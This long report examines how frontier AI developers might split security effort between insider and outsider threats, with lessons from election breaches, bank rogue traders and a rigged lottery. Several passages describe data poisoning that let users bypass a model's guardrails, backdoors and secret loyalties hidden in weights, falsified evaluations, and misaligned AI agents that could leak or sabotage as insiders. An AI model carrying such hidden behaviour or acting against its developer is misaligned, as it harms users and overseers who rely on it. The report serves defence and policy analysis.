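# Insider and Outsider Threats to Frontier AI Systems: How to Divide the Security Effort

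## What counts as an insider, and what does an AI developer have to protect?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and most are large language models. A handful of companies build them, and each company's security chief has a fixed budget for defending against both outsiders and insiders. Outsiders have no right to be on the network and have to break in. Insiders have a badge and an account that the company gave them. Some spending protects against both groups, but the security chief has to divide the rest, because patching servers faster will not stop a researcher from copying files they are allowed to open, and careful hiring will not fix a hole in the firewall.

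### Who is an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly in *Defining Insider Threats*, as "any person who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, which range from its buildings to its networks. This includes every employee, as well as a repair person with a pass. The insider *threat* is the potential for such a person to do harm with that access or understanding, knowingly or not.

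For dividing a budget, it is more useful to define an insider narrowly, as a person who misuses authorised access. This could be an employee, a contractor, a vendor's worker or an executive. An outsider is an attacker with no authorised access. A recruited insider is an insider who acts for an outside party, which may have paid, persuaded or coerced the person, or planted them in the job. CISA uses the term "collusive threat" for much the same thing. Recruited insiders complicate the accounting because the money and the plan come from outside while the access comes from inside, so budget lines for "foreign intelligence services" and "staff" can both cover the same event.

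Some insiders cause harm through carelessness rather than malice. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows a rule and ignores it (by holding a secure door open for a stranger, say), from accidents such as mistyping an email address. In March 2026, for example, the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code became public by mistake, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Training and safe default settings help with people who are not trying to get around them, but they help less against a malicious insider, who has had the same training and knows the settings. Outsiders can also exploit carelessness by deceiving staff, and deception is getting easier. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide added material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

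Several cases sit near the line.

- **Stolen credentials.** A hacker who logs in with an engineer's password is an outsider, although the logs show the engineer. Telling the two apart is hard in practice. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, makes this point in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*: with legitimate credentials in use, malice, error and a hijacked account look much alike. Vetting the engineer does nothing about the stolen password. Limiting what the engineer's account can reach helps either way, and the research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, likewise notes that measures against insiders also hinder attackers who pose as them.
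- **Contractors and cloud providers' staff.** They are insiders if they misuse the access they hold. A technician at a cloud company may be able to touch the machines that hold a model, yet the developer did not hire the technician and cannot read the personnel file. The developer has to rely on the contract and on encryption. RAND files vendors with access to information under supply-chain attacks and keeps bribery and planted job candidates under human intelligence, so two security teams could easily book the same technician to different budget lines.
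- **Former employees.** CISA counts them as insiders ("has or had"). On the narrower test they become outsiders once the company closes their accounts, though outsiders who remember a good deal.
- **AI agents.** Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that a model with authorised access can leak or sabotage much as an employee can, and that most official definitions miss it because they refer to "a person". They have a point about monitoring, which carries over to software fairly well. Interviews, background checks and exit procedures carry over less well, which is a reason to keep the word "insider" for people when dividing money between them and outsiders.

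### How a frontier model is made, and who touches it

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes the model (the trained network, with its architecture and weights) from the larger system into which a company integrates it. Developers produce and use a model in roughly five stages.

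**Data.** Engineers collect text, code and other material, much of it from the public web, and filter out what they do not want. An outsider can tamper with this data without breaking into anything. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails.

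During **pre-training**, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across the whole dataset, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the predictions. Engineers save intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, divides the work into pre-training proper, a "midtraining" stage and a further stage that extends the model to longer documents. Pre-training is expensive. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

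**Post-training.** A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training shapes that behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. *Olmo 3* describes three methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful outputs. Post-training now matters for capabilities as well as behaviour. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news story on the international scientific assessment of that name, says developers' efforts to improve capabilities are shifting towards this stage.

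**Evaluation.** Staff test what the model can do and what it tends to do, and executives use the results to decide whether it is safe to use or release.

**Deployment.** The developer runs the model on servers, for customers and for its own staff. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. Internal use is becoming more important. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as a company nears full automation of AI research, more of a model's value will come from the research it does in-house than from serving customers.

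Job titles differ between companies, but the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Main assets | Who handles them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw and filtered datasets, filtering code | Data engineers, data vendors |
| Pre-training | Weights and checkpoints, architecture, training code | Pre-training researchers, cluster engineers, data-centre technicians |
| Post-training | Example answers and ratings, reward code, finished weights | Post-training researchers, contracted writers and raters |
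| Evaluation | Test questions, grading code, results | Evaluation researchers, outside testers, executives who act on the results |
| Deployment | Running copies of the weights, serving code, monitoring logs | Inference and product engineers, cloud providers' staff |

Know-how appears in every row and has no fixed location. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of those methods can be explained in a short conversation. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though they can then benefit from it in every later model. Weights are easier to guard because they run to terabytes,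 nobody can memorise them, and most of the people who work with a model never need to read the raw file.

### Theft and tampering

Information security has standard terms for what can go wrong. Confidentiality means keeping an asset from being copied, and integrity means keeping it from being secretly changed. (A third property, availability, means keeping systems running. Banerjee and Aarne judge that the market already takes care of it, since outages cost revenue.)

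Theft of weights is a breach of confidentiality, but the developer still has a working model. The harm comes from whoever holds the copy, who can remove the safety training and run the model without monitoring. Running a model costs a tiny fraction of what training it cost, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

Tampering turns a developer's model against its users. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up on ordinary performance tests, but subversion is harder to find. It can be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, or a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests. Banerjee and Aarne thought the most sophisticated secret loyalties were beyond the models they were writing about, but expected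 models to become capable of them soon. An investigator can hope to find the altered line of code in conventional software, but an alteration to a model is mixed into the weights with everything else the model learned.

These harms also differ in how they can be repaired. A developer that discovers tampering can go back to a clean checkpoint if it has one and knows when the tampering began, but the damage grows with every month before the discovery. A falsified evaluation causes harm only when an executive relies on it to release a dangerous model.

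The two harms also call for different defences. Copying weights means moving a very large file out, so a company can cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. Thiergart and colleagues want that cap built into the hardware, so that it holds even when other measures fail. The cap would not stop someone from altering a few hundred training examples or one line in a grading script, because those changes are small and move data in rather than out. In the same draft standard, the construction rules for buildings also depend on whether the company fears only theft of weights and keys, or sabotage and theft of know-how as well. A security chief who has set a budget for insider threats therefore still has to decide which defences to spend it on.

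### RAND's security levels

The usual measure of how well a developer protects its weights is a scale RAND published in 2024 after interviewing about thirty experts. RAND defined five classes of attacker by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. It matched the levels against 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery.

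| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some limited skill, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has much less money and skill but far more access |
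| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, help from the state |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, access built up over decades |

RAND's scale first requires protection against insiders at SL3. A company can fully meet SL2 without any protection against its own staff, and RAND warns that insiders are then "one of the biggest risks" it has left. SL3 covers both a criminal gang with a million dollars and a disgruntled senior researcher with a login. RAND grouped them because stopping either costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 requires both sets. The scale gives no order for buying them if a company cannot yet afford both, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the scale to know-how in 2026, decline to rank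 the measures within a level.

Insiders are still a threat above SL3. Each attacker class has all the capacities of the classes below it, and the state operations that define SL4 and SL5 include specialists in human intelligence, whose job is to recruit people. A company at SL3 might well stop a lone employee with a grudge and still lose its weights to an employee whom a foreign service has trained and equipped.

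RAND's 2024 scale also covers only one of the two harms, theft of weights. RAND set integrity aside, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of levels for tampering.

Two years later, the scale is still in use and others are extending it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set of levels for know-how. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among the contributors, which doesn't imply that they endorse all of it. The draft adds research, software, inputs and outputs to weights as things to protect, and adds integrity and availability to confidentiality as aims. It sorts staff into five tiers by the sensitivity of their access, with deeper vetting at each step. The task force wants companies to be able to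 reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for that or whether governments must help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than twenty leaders from industry, government and research, includes personnel vetting among the jobs that companies and governments need to do together.

People outside the companies mostly have to guess where each one stands on the scale. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with some well behind. If that was right, most had only just reached the levels at which their own staff begin to count as a threat.

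## What have election insiders done?

Election offices, like AI developers, face threats from both outsiders and insiders. Foreign intelligence services probe their networks, and thousands of local officials have access to the voting machines. The offices also protect both kinds of asset, those someone might copy (software and passwords) and those someone might change (votes). Prosecutions and lawsuits have publicly documented several insider cases in unusual detail.

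### Mesa County, Colorado

As the elected clerk of Mesa County, Tina Peters was in charge of its elections and the staff who ran them. The case against her began with a routine software update, according to Tow (2026), writing for the Colorado Court of Appeals in *People v. Peters*. Every other year, state employees and staff of the vendor, Dominion Voting Systems, install new election software on each county's server. In 2021 Mesa County asked, through Dominion, whether members of the public could attend. Jesse Romero, who managed the state's team, refused on security grounds and suggested that the county show people the security-camera recording instead.

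About a month before the update, Peters held a meeting in her office where an activist, Douglas Frank, gave a presentation on alleged fraud in the 2020 election. Frank and one of Peters's managers, Sandra Brown, both said opening the machines would be illegal. Peters invited Frank to the update anyway, to perform an "audit", and he said he could send a team.

Peters now had to get an outsider past the state's attendance rules. She falsely told her staff that a man named Gerald Wood was a new administrative assistant. At her request, her deputy asked the personnel department to give Wood a badge with the same highly restricted access as Brown's, and the IT desk gave Wood a login. Wood then gave the badge to the deputy, as Peters had instructed. Peters also had the deputy switch off the cameras in the room a week before the update, although the county's practice was to leave them on at all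 times.

The day before the update, Peters let in Conan Hayes, an associate of Frank's, with Wood's badge. Hayes made a complete copy of the election server. The next day, Peters introduced Hayes to the state's technician as Wood and secretly filmed the update on her phone. After the technician had finished, Hayes copied the server again, and Peters later shipped him the second copy.

A state rule prohibited almost all of this, but it depended on the county telling the truth about who worked there. Romero testified that he would have told the technician to "pack up and leave" had he known who Hayes was. The county employee who set up Wood's login testified that he would also have refused. Several people could have stopped the breach, but each of them either believed Peters or followed her orders.

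A couple of months later, screenshots showing the county's confidential passwords appeared online, and the state opened an investigation. According to *Addressing Insider Threats in Elections* (2021), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, the key-card log helped identify the source because it had recorded the borrowed badge. The analysis adds that the state might have missed the breach if the people holding the copies had not discussed them so publicly. A thief who used the files quietly would have left investigators much less evidence.

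The secretary of state withdrew approval for the county's voting equipment and ordered the county to replace it. In October 2021 a judge barred Peters from any role in that November's election, and The Colorado Sun (2021) reported that the state supreme court declined to hear her appeal.

A grand jury indicted Peters on ten counts, none of which alleged that she had changed a vote. In 2024 a jury convicted her on seven, including three of attempting to influence a public servant and one of conspiracy to commit criminal impersonation. The trial judge sentenced her to six months in jail followed by eight years and three months in prison. President Trump pardoned her in December 2025, but the appeals court ruled in April 2026 that a president cannot pardon state crimes. It upheld all seven convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the trial judge had punished her partly for her speech.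 *People v. Peters*, the Colorado Bar Association's summary of the ruling, describes her offence as "her deceitful actions", not her belief in election fraud.

Governor Jared Polis then commuted the sentence. Riccardi (2026), in *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence*, attributed the decision to pressure from the president. Peters left prison on 1 June 2026 after roughly 600 days and repeated her claims about voting machines in an interview the same day. On 21 September the Colorado Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, which left the convictions in place. Her lawyers were working towards a December deadline to petition the US Supreme Court, according to News Facts Network's *Tina Peters Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado Election Convictions* (2026). Slevin (2026), in *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again*,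 pointed out that her parole terms do not bar her from election work, and an elections office in California had shown interest.

### Coffee County, Georgia, and two smaller incidents

A few months before the Mesa breach, Misty Hampton, the elections supervisor of Coffee County, openly let outsiders into her office. She had written that they were "welcome in our office anytime", which was taken as a "written invitation", The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, citing the state's investigation. On 7 January 2021 a local Republican chair, Cathy Latham, and a bail bondsman, Scott Hall, arrived with a team from the data-forensics firm SullivanStrickler. A nonprofit run by Sidney Powell, a lawyer allied with Trump, paid the firm $26,000. A member of the county's election board was also there, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The team spent several hours copying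 voting software and equipment. Outsiders got access at least three more times that month, and more than a dozen people in several states later opened the copies, according to court records cited by Lawfare.

Skoglund (2022), an expert declaration in a lawsuit over Georgia's voting machines, found no authorisation for the visits, only an "illusion of authorization" that rested on the board member's title, the supervisor's cooperation, the standing of the lawyers involved and the number of people willing to go along. At some point the date on the central vote-counting machine was also changed twice, and nobody changed it back. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Did Coffee County breach put future elections at risk?* noted that no votes were altered. However, the people who had come to copy the system could evidently alter it too.

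Cameras recorded the visitors, but a senior state official was still denying the breach in April 2022, fifteen months later. The Current (2022), a Georgia news outlet, traces the state's reversal to a video that surfaced that spring. Much of the evidence came from campaigners who had been suing the state over its voting machines since 2017. Route Fifty's *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit that challenged Georgia’s electronic voting machine system* (2025) reported that the federal judge in that case credited them with helping to expose the breach.

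According to Lawfare, the state's investigation started in August 2022 and took 13 months. Powell and Hall pleaded guilty in a wider conspiracy case against Trump and others. In November 2025 a new prosecutor dropped what remained of that case. He reasoned that the "primary architect" of the Coffee County breach and a principal accomplice had already pleaded guilty, so pursuing Hampton and Latham would not serve the state (Georgia Recorder, 2025). The judge dismissed the charges the same day (Arroyo, 2025, *Fulton County Judge Dismisses Georgia Conspiracy Case Against Trump*). The official who let outsiders in therefore has no conviction in Georgia, while the one in Colorado was sentenced to nearly nine years, which makes the courts a quite unpredictable way for an organisation to deter its staff.

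In Ohio, someone inside a county commissioner's office connected a private laptop to the county network, and state officials believed a government employee had probably helped. The Brennan Center reports that the laptop captured network traffic, which activists later shared at a conference, but did not reach the voting systems and apparently picked up nothing sensitive. In Fulton County, Pennsylvania, the commissioners let a private firm examine the voting machines after the 2020 election, and the state withdrew its approval of the machines in 2021. The county defied a court order in 2022 by letting a second firm copy the machines, and the state supreme court held the county in contempt in 2023.

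In Colorado, Georgia and Pennsylvania, election insiders gave access to outsiders who had the technical skill. Better-patched servers would not have helped in any of the three cases.

### Insiders who changed votes

Insiders have needed less technology to change votes than to copy software. Domenick DeMuro was a judge of elections in South Philadelphia, the elected official who runs a single polling place in Pennsylvania. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to taking bribes to add votes for a political consultant's candidates. He voted repeatedly at a voting machine when nobody was looking. Federal prosecutors counted 27 false votes in the 2014 primary, 40 in 2015 and 46 in 2016, roughly 15 to 23 per cent of the polling place's total each time. DeMuro also certified the results. The consultant, former congressman Michael Myers, pleaded guilty in 2022 and went to prison.

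A larger scheme in Clay County, Kentucky, involved a circuit judge, the school superintendent, the county clerk and several election officers, who bought votes in elections between 2002 and 2006. On new electronic machines, officers also let voters walk away believing they had finished when a confirmation screen remained, then changed their choices. A federal jury convicted eight people in 2010. An appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013 because the jury had heard inadmissible evidence, and several defendants then pleaded guilty.

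### An attack from outside

In the summer of 2016, officers of Russia's military intelligence service broke into the Illinois voter registration database. They needed no accomplice, because a faulty public web page let them type commands into a field and passed those commands to the database. After about three weeks, the state's technicians noticed that the server was overloaded and blocked their access. Senate investigators later estimated that up to 200,000 records were exposed, while a US indictment put the number at about 500,000. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the hackers could have changed or deleted records, but found no sign that they had. The hackers could not reach the votes, because the registration database is separate from the machines that count them.

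| Case | Access | Effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa County, 2021 | Clerk's authority over badges, cameras and staff | Server copied twice, passwords leaked, no votes changed | Passwords appeared online about two months later |
| Coffee County, 2021 | Supervisor let visitors in | Software copied, no votes changed | Lawsuit and video, more than a year later |
| Philadelphia, 2014–16 | Ran the polling place | 113 false votes | Federal investigation, years later |
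| Clay County, 2002–06 | Ran polling places and county offices | Votes bought and altered | Federal investigation, years later |
| Illinois, 2016 | None; a flaw in a website | Voter records copied, none known to be changed | Overloaded server, about three weeks later |

In these cases only insiders changed votes, and they went undetected for longer. The Russian attack produced unusual traffic, whereas a clerk arranging a badge appears to be doing her job. Five cases cannot establish a rate, and the table would omit any intrusion that nobody noticed. Coffee County has experienced both insider and outsider attacks. In 2021, the person who should have raised the alarm let the intruders in. When a cyberattack later hit the county, it informed federal authorities and began tracing the source, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

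### What limits the damage

Paper ballots provide most of the protection against tampering because software cannot change them. Colorado counties keep their ballots for 25 months, so anyone who doubted Mesa County's 2020 result had better evidence available in the ballots than in a copy of the server.

Someone still has to guard the paper ballots. Many offices have two people from opposing parties handle ballots and equipment together, on the theory that neither will help the other side cheat. This works only if the second person is independent of the first. Brown and the deputy clerk were both present for parts of the Mesa scheme, but both reported to Peters. Custody logs record who opened which room or container and when. The Brennan Center wants key-card logs and round-the-clock video of voting systems, and it wants state officials to have access to both, since Peters controlled her own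 cameras. It also suggests that election staff accompany vendors at all times.

The last control is an audit of the paper ballots. A risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark developed in the late 2000s, checks the reported winner against a random sample of those ballots. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand.

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 51,000 votes for A and 49,000 for B, a margin of two percentage points. Officials want a risk limit of 5 per cent.

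1. Before the audit, officials commit to the machines' reading of every individual ballot, so that nobody can adjust it later.
2. They roll dice in public to generate the random numbers that select the ballots.
3. A bipartisan team pulls those ballots and compares each one with the machine's reading.
4. If every ballot matches, the audit ends. If some do not, the team draws more, up to a full hand count if necessary.

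The sample size follows from the margin. If B actually won or tied, the machines must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, because turning one B vote into an A vote shifts the margin by two. At least 1 per cent of the ballots are therefore wrong, and a ballot drawn at random matches with a probability of at most 0.99. The chance that *n* ballots all match is at most 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So 299 ballots are enough if all of them match. (Audits in practice usually start with a few more, so that one stray mark does not force a second round.)

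A sample of 299 ballots would also be enough for ten million voters, because the sample size depends on the margin and not on the size of the electorate. A ten-point lead needs 59 ballots and a half-point lead needs 1,197. If the machines cannot report how they read each ballot, the team can only look at how the sampled votes divide, and a standard method then needs about 15,000 ballots on average for the two-point race.

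### Checking an election without trusting the people who ran it

Such an audit does not depend on the honesty of the vendor or of whoever had access to the server. The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack called the underlying property software independence, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The broader principle is independent verification, which means checking a result without relying on the people or machines that produced it. It works against both insiders and outsiders, so money spent on it does not have to be divided between the two. *Securing the 2024 Election* (Tisler and Norden, 2023) recommends audits for both insider threats and cyberattacks.

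However, an audit compares the machines with the paper, so it works only if the paper is genuine and complete. If DeMuro's polling place had used paper ballots, each false vote would have produced a real ballot that matched its record. The fraud could have shown up as more ballots than voters in the sign-in book, but DeMuro supervised the people who kept the book. No count can detect bought votes. An audit that samples scanned ballots will also miss any that were never scanned. The Colorado Sun notes that more than 500 uncounted ballots from an earlier election turned up in a drop box outside Peters's office.

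A clerk is responsible for the paper ballots as well as the server. The safer claim is that an election can be checked without trusting any single person who ran it, as long as no one person can get at both the machines and the ballots. Trust is then needed only for a few physical tasks, which rivals can watch each other perform.

### What in AI development resembles a paper ballot?

An AI counterpart would be a record that a dishonest employee cannot alter and that someone else can check with reasonable effort. Evaluation results come closest, since a separate team can rerun the same tests on the same weights.

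An AI developer can detect tampering with stored files by using something like the seal on a ballot box. It can compute a cryptographic hash of its weights, datasets and code, and give the hash to someone outside the team. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, so a later comparison shows whether the model on the servers is the one the evaluators tested. Like a seal, the hash cannot show that the contents were sound to begin with.

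Training is harder to check. A developer that keeps its data, code and checkpoints can repeat part of the run and compare the results, but repeating all of it would cost about as much as the original. Large runs also rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice, so a small difference proves little.

Election auditors can check a count against the ballots that voters marked, but there is no comparable record of what a model's weights should be that would expose hidden behaviour. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a backdoor. Overturning the two-point race would require corrupting at least 1,000 ballots, so 299 random draws would probably find one of them. But a backdoor can be triggered by a single phrase, which 299,000 random prompts would probably miss.

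Mesa County's paper ballots protected its vote count but could not undo the copying of its server. Similarly, a developer can check a suspect evaluation afterwards, but it has to prevent the theft of its weights because a theft cannot be undone.

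## What have insiders in finance done?

Banks, like election offices, face attacks from both insiders and outsiders, and they have developed standard controls against their own staff through long experience with embezzlement. Their losses are also easier to compare because they are measured in money.

### Two rogue traders

A trading firm normally separates its front office, where traders buy and sell, from its back office, where other staff confirm, record and settle the trades. This is called segregation of duties, and it ensures that nobody both carries out a task and checks it. At Barings, a London merchant bank, Nick Leeson ran both offices of the Singapore futures subsidiary.

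Barings had authorised Leeson to trade Japanese futures on the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. He was supposed to profit from small price differences between the two exchanges, which carries little risk. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the official British inquiry, he instead bet on whether Japanese shares and bonds would rise or fall, and did so for two and a half years. He moved the losses into secret accounts. He controlled the back office, so he could alter the details of trades and hide them from his superiors.

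At the end of 1994, Leeson's hidden losses exceeded £200 million, while the Barings group's draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million. Most of the losses came in the last two weeks of February 1995, when every market he had bet on moved against him. The total reached £927 million once administrators had closed his positions. Barings, which had about £350 million in capital, collapsed.

Barings' managers had plenty of warning. Leeson's supposedly low-risk trading at one point brought in more than 60 per cent of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue. Barings companies sent the Singapore office funds equal to twice the group's capital, and nobody made Leeson justify the requests. An internal audit in August 1994 identified many of the weaknesses, but managers acted on it slowly or not at all. Leeson reported to several managers, none of whom took responsibility for supervising him. The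 inquiry concluded that the business was not especially complex and that people had failed to do their jobs.

Société Générale, a large French bank, did separate its offices, and Jérôme Kerviel still lost far more. Kerviel, a trader in Paris, was supposed to hedge each position with an opposite one. Instead, he made huge one-sided bets on share indices and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so the bank's systems showed little risk. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's own inspectors, counted 947 of these fictitious trades. Kerviel gave many of them a start date far in the future, because the bank would ask the other party to confirm them only a few days before that date. He cancelled them before the bank asked and entered new ones.

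He had to hide his profits too, because large profits would have revealed large bets. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and a sale of the same shares at €53, which created a fictitious loss of €22.7 million. When colleagues asked questions, he lied, and he seven times supported his answers with forged emails.

By the end of 2007 Kerviel had made a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. In the first weeks of January 2008 he built a new position of €49 billion. The bank discovered it on 20 January and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his earlier profit.

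The separation of duties had broken down in several places. Kerviel's desk had no manager from mid-January to the end of March 2007, and in March he approved the earnings of his own main account. The software let traders enter accounting adjustments that only their assistants were supposed to make. Kerviel's assistant, who belonged to a different division and was meant to be the first check on him, had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. The inspectors saw signs of collusion and left the question to the courts, but only Kerviel stood trial.

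As at Barings, the profits should have prompted questions. Kerviel declared €25 million from trading on the bank's own account in 2007, although the strategy he described could have earned only about €3 million. The derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice about his trades. A senior manager asked four times about Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays and accepted the explanation that his father had died. Société Générale found that staff in the control departments had nearly always followed their written procedures, but no procedure covered cancelled trades or trades with a delayed start. The fraud surfaced when accounting staff checked how much capital the bank needed to hold in case its trading partners defaulted.

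The inspectors worked for the bank and so had a reason to emphasize Kerviel's cunning, but they also listed warnings that the bank had missed. In 2016 a French appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million, citing the bank's own failings.

### More ordinary fraud

Most fraud by bank staff is smaller and less dramatic. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 80 cases of computer-assisted fraud, mainly from US financial firms. The team worked at CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and used files from the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds and outsiders 13.

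The insiders had typically been trusted for years. In the 47 cases with usable dates, they had worked for their employer for more than five years on average before the fraud began. The fraud then went undetected for nearly 32 months on average, and employers took almost five more months to call the police.

Most of the insiders needed no technical skill. In 57 of the 80 cases, the culprit used access that came with the job or got around a procedure by non-technical means, such as hand-delivering a doctored bank statement. Only six culprits held technical posts. One of them, a lead software developer at a credit card company, guessed a colleague's password and planted a backdoor in the rewards program. The developer collected 46 million points and turned some into $300,000 in cash.

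Losses depended heavily on the job:

| Role | Insiders | Average duration | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 31 | 33 months | $1,502,736 |
| Accounting staff | 6 | 41 months | $472,096 |
| Customer service staff | 14 | 10 months | $191,338 |
| Technical staff | 4 | 26 months | $104,430 |
| Analysts | 3 | 20 months | $54,785 |

One very large case inflates the managers' average. The median loss from managers' fraud was about $200,000, against $112,000 for everyone below them. The other groups are so small that one case can move their averages a lot, but it makes sense that accountants' frauds lasted longest, since accountants were often the people who would have checked for fraud. Bank accountants can move money, but at an AI developer the researchers and engineers can reach the weights, so the developer should not infer that its technical staff are safer.

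People caught most of the frauds. Where the files recorded the method of detection, audits uncovered 41 per cent of cases, other non-technical means, such as customers' complaints and colleagues' suspicions, uncovered 39 per cent, and software uncovered 6 per cent. Some employers were slow to act. A temporary worker at one bank stole 12 deposit bags over three months, and the bank investigated only after the twelfth customer complained.

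Almost all the cases that Cummings and colleagues chose had ended in a conviction. Their sample leaves out employees whom a bank quietly dismissed and frauds that software blocked before any money was lost, so the 6 per cent probably understates what software can do. They added the 13 outside cases only for an informal comparison, so the ratio of 67 to 13 reflects how they built the sample and is not an estimate of how often insiders are to blame.

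### A lottery with a hidden trigger

The closest precedent for a backdoor in an AI model comes from American state lotteries. Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built the computers that several states used to draw winning numbers. He also wrote the software for those computers.

Investigators later examined three of these machines in Wisconsin. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), one file contained code that took over when three conditions held:

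1. It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December, except in leap years).
2. The time was after 8 p.m.
3. The day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

On any other occasion the machine drew random numbers. When all three conditions held, the code calculated the starting values for the draw from facts Tipton knew in advance, such as the name of the machine and the range of numbers in the game. He could then work out a short list of combinations that was certain to include the winning one.

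In late 2007 Tipton gave a friend, Robert Rhodes, index cards covered in numbers and told him to play them in the Wisconsin draw of 29 December. Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot, worth $783,257 as a lump sum after tax. Three years later Rhodes lost his nerve and played only some of the numbers. The trigger worked, but the winning combination was on a card he had not used, so nobody had any reason to notice.

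An outside laboratory had checked the machines' security, but it examined a legitimate version of the file, and the one on the Wisconsin machines was different. According to an investigator's affidavit cited in ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*, someone added the extra code after the audit. Rhodes gave a more elaborate account, in which Tipton boasted of compiling the software on camera while an external auditor watched online, and slipping in an altered file with the same size and checksum. (A checksum does the same job as a cryptographic hash but is less secure, because a skilled programmer can alter a file and still match a simple checksum.)

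Testing the finished machines would probably not have helped much. Wisconsin held this draw twice a week, so the four rigged draws between December 2007 and December 2010 were among more than 300. A tester who replayed 20 of those draws at random, with the clock set to the right date each time, would have had about a 75% chance of missing all four. Even if the tester had picked a rigged draw, its six numbers would have looked ordinary. The tester would have had to run that draw twice and notice that the numbers were the same, which is how the investigators eventually confirmed the problem.

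Tipton was caught because he got greedy. In December 2010 he bought a winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot himself, at a petrol station near his office in Iowa. A year later a New York lawyer tried to claim the prize without naming the buyer, but the Iowa lottery refused to pay an anonymous winner. According to Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery*, the case file was still barely half an inch thick after more than two years, when it reached the prosecutor Rob Sand in 2014. Investigators then published the shop's video footage, and colleagues recognised Tipton.

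A jury convicted Tipton in 2015 without direct evidence of tampering, because the computers he had worked on had been wiped or destroyed. But the Wisconsin machines had survived in a locked store, and Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* described the find as the first digital evidence in the case. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 to a scheme that had taken $2.2 million from five states, and was sentenced to up to 25 years. The authorities had missed an earlier chance in 2006, when a tipster reported that his brother Tommy had $500,000 in consecutively numbered banknotes. According to ABA Journal, they did not then know that Tommy's brother had built the computer that picked the numbers.

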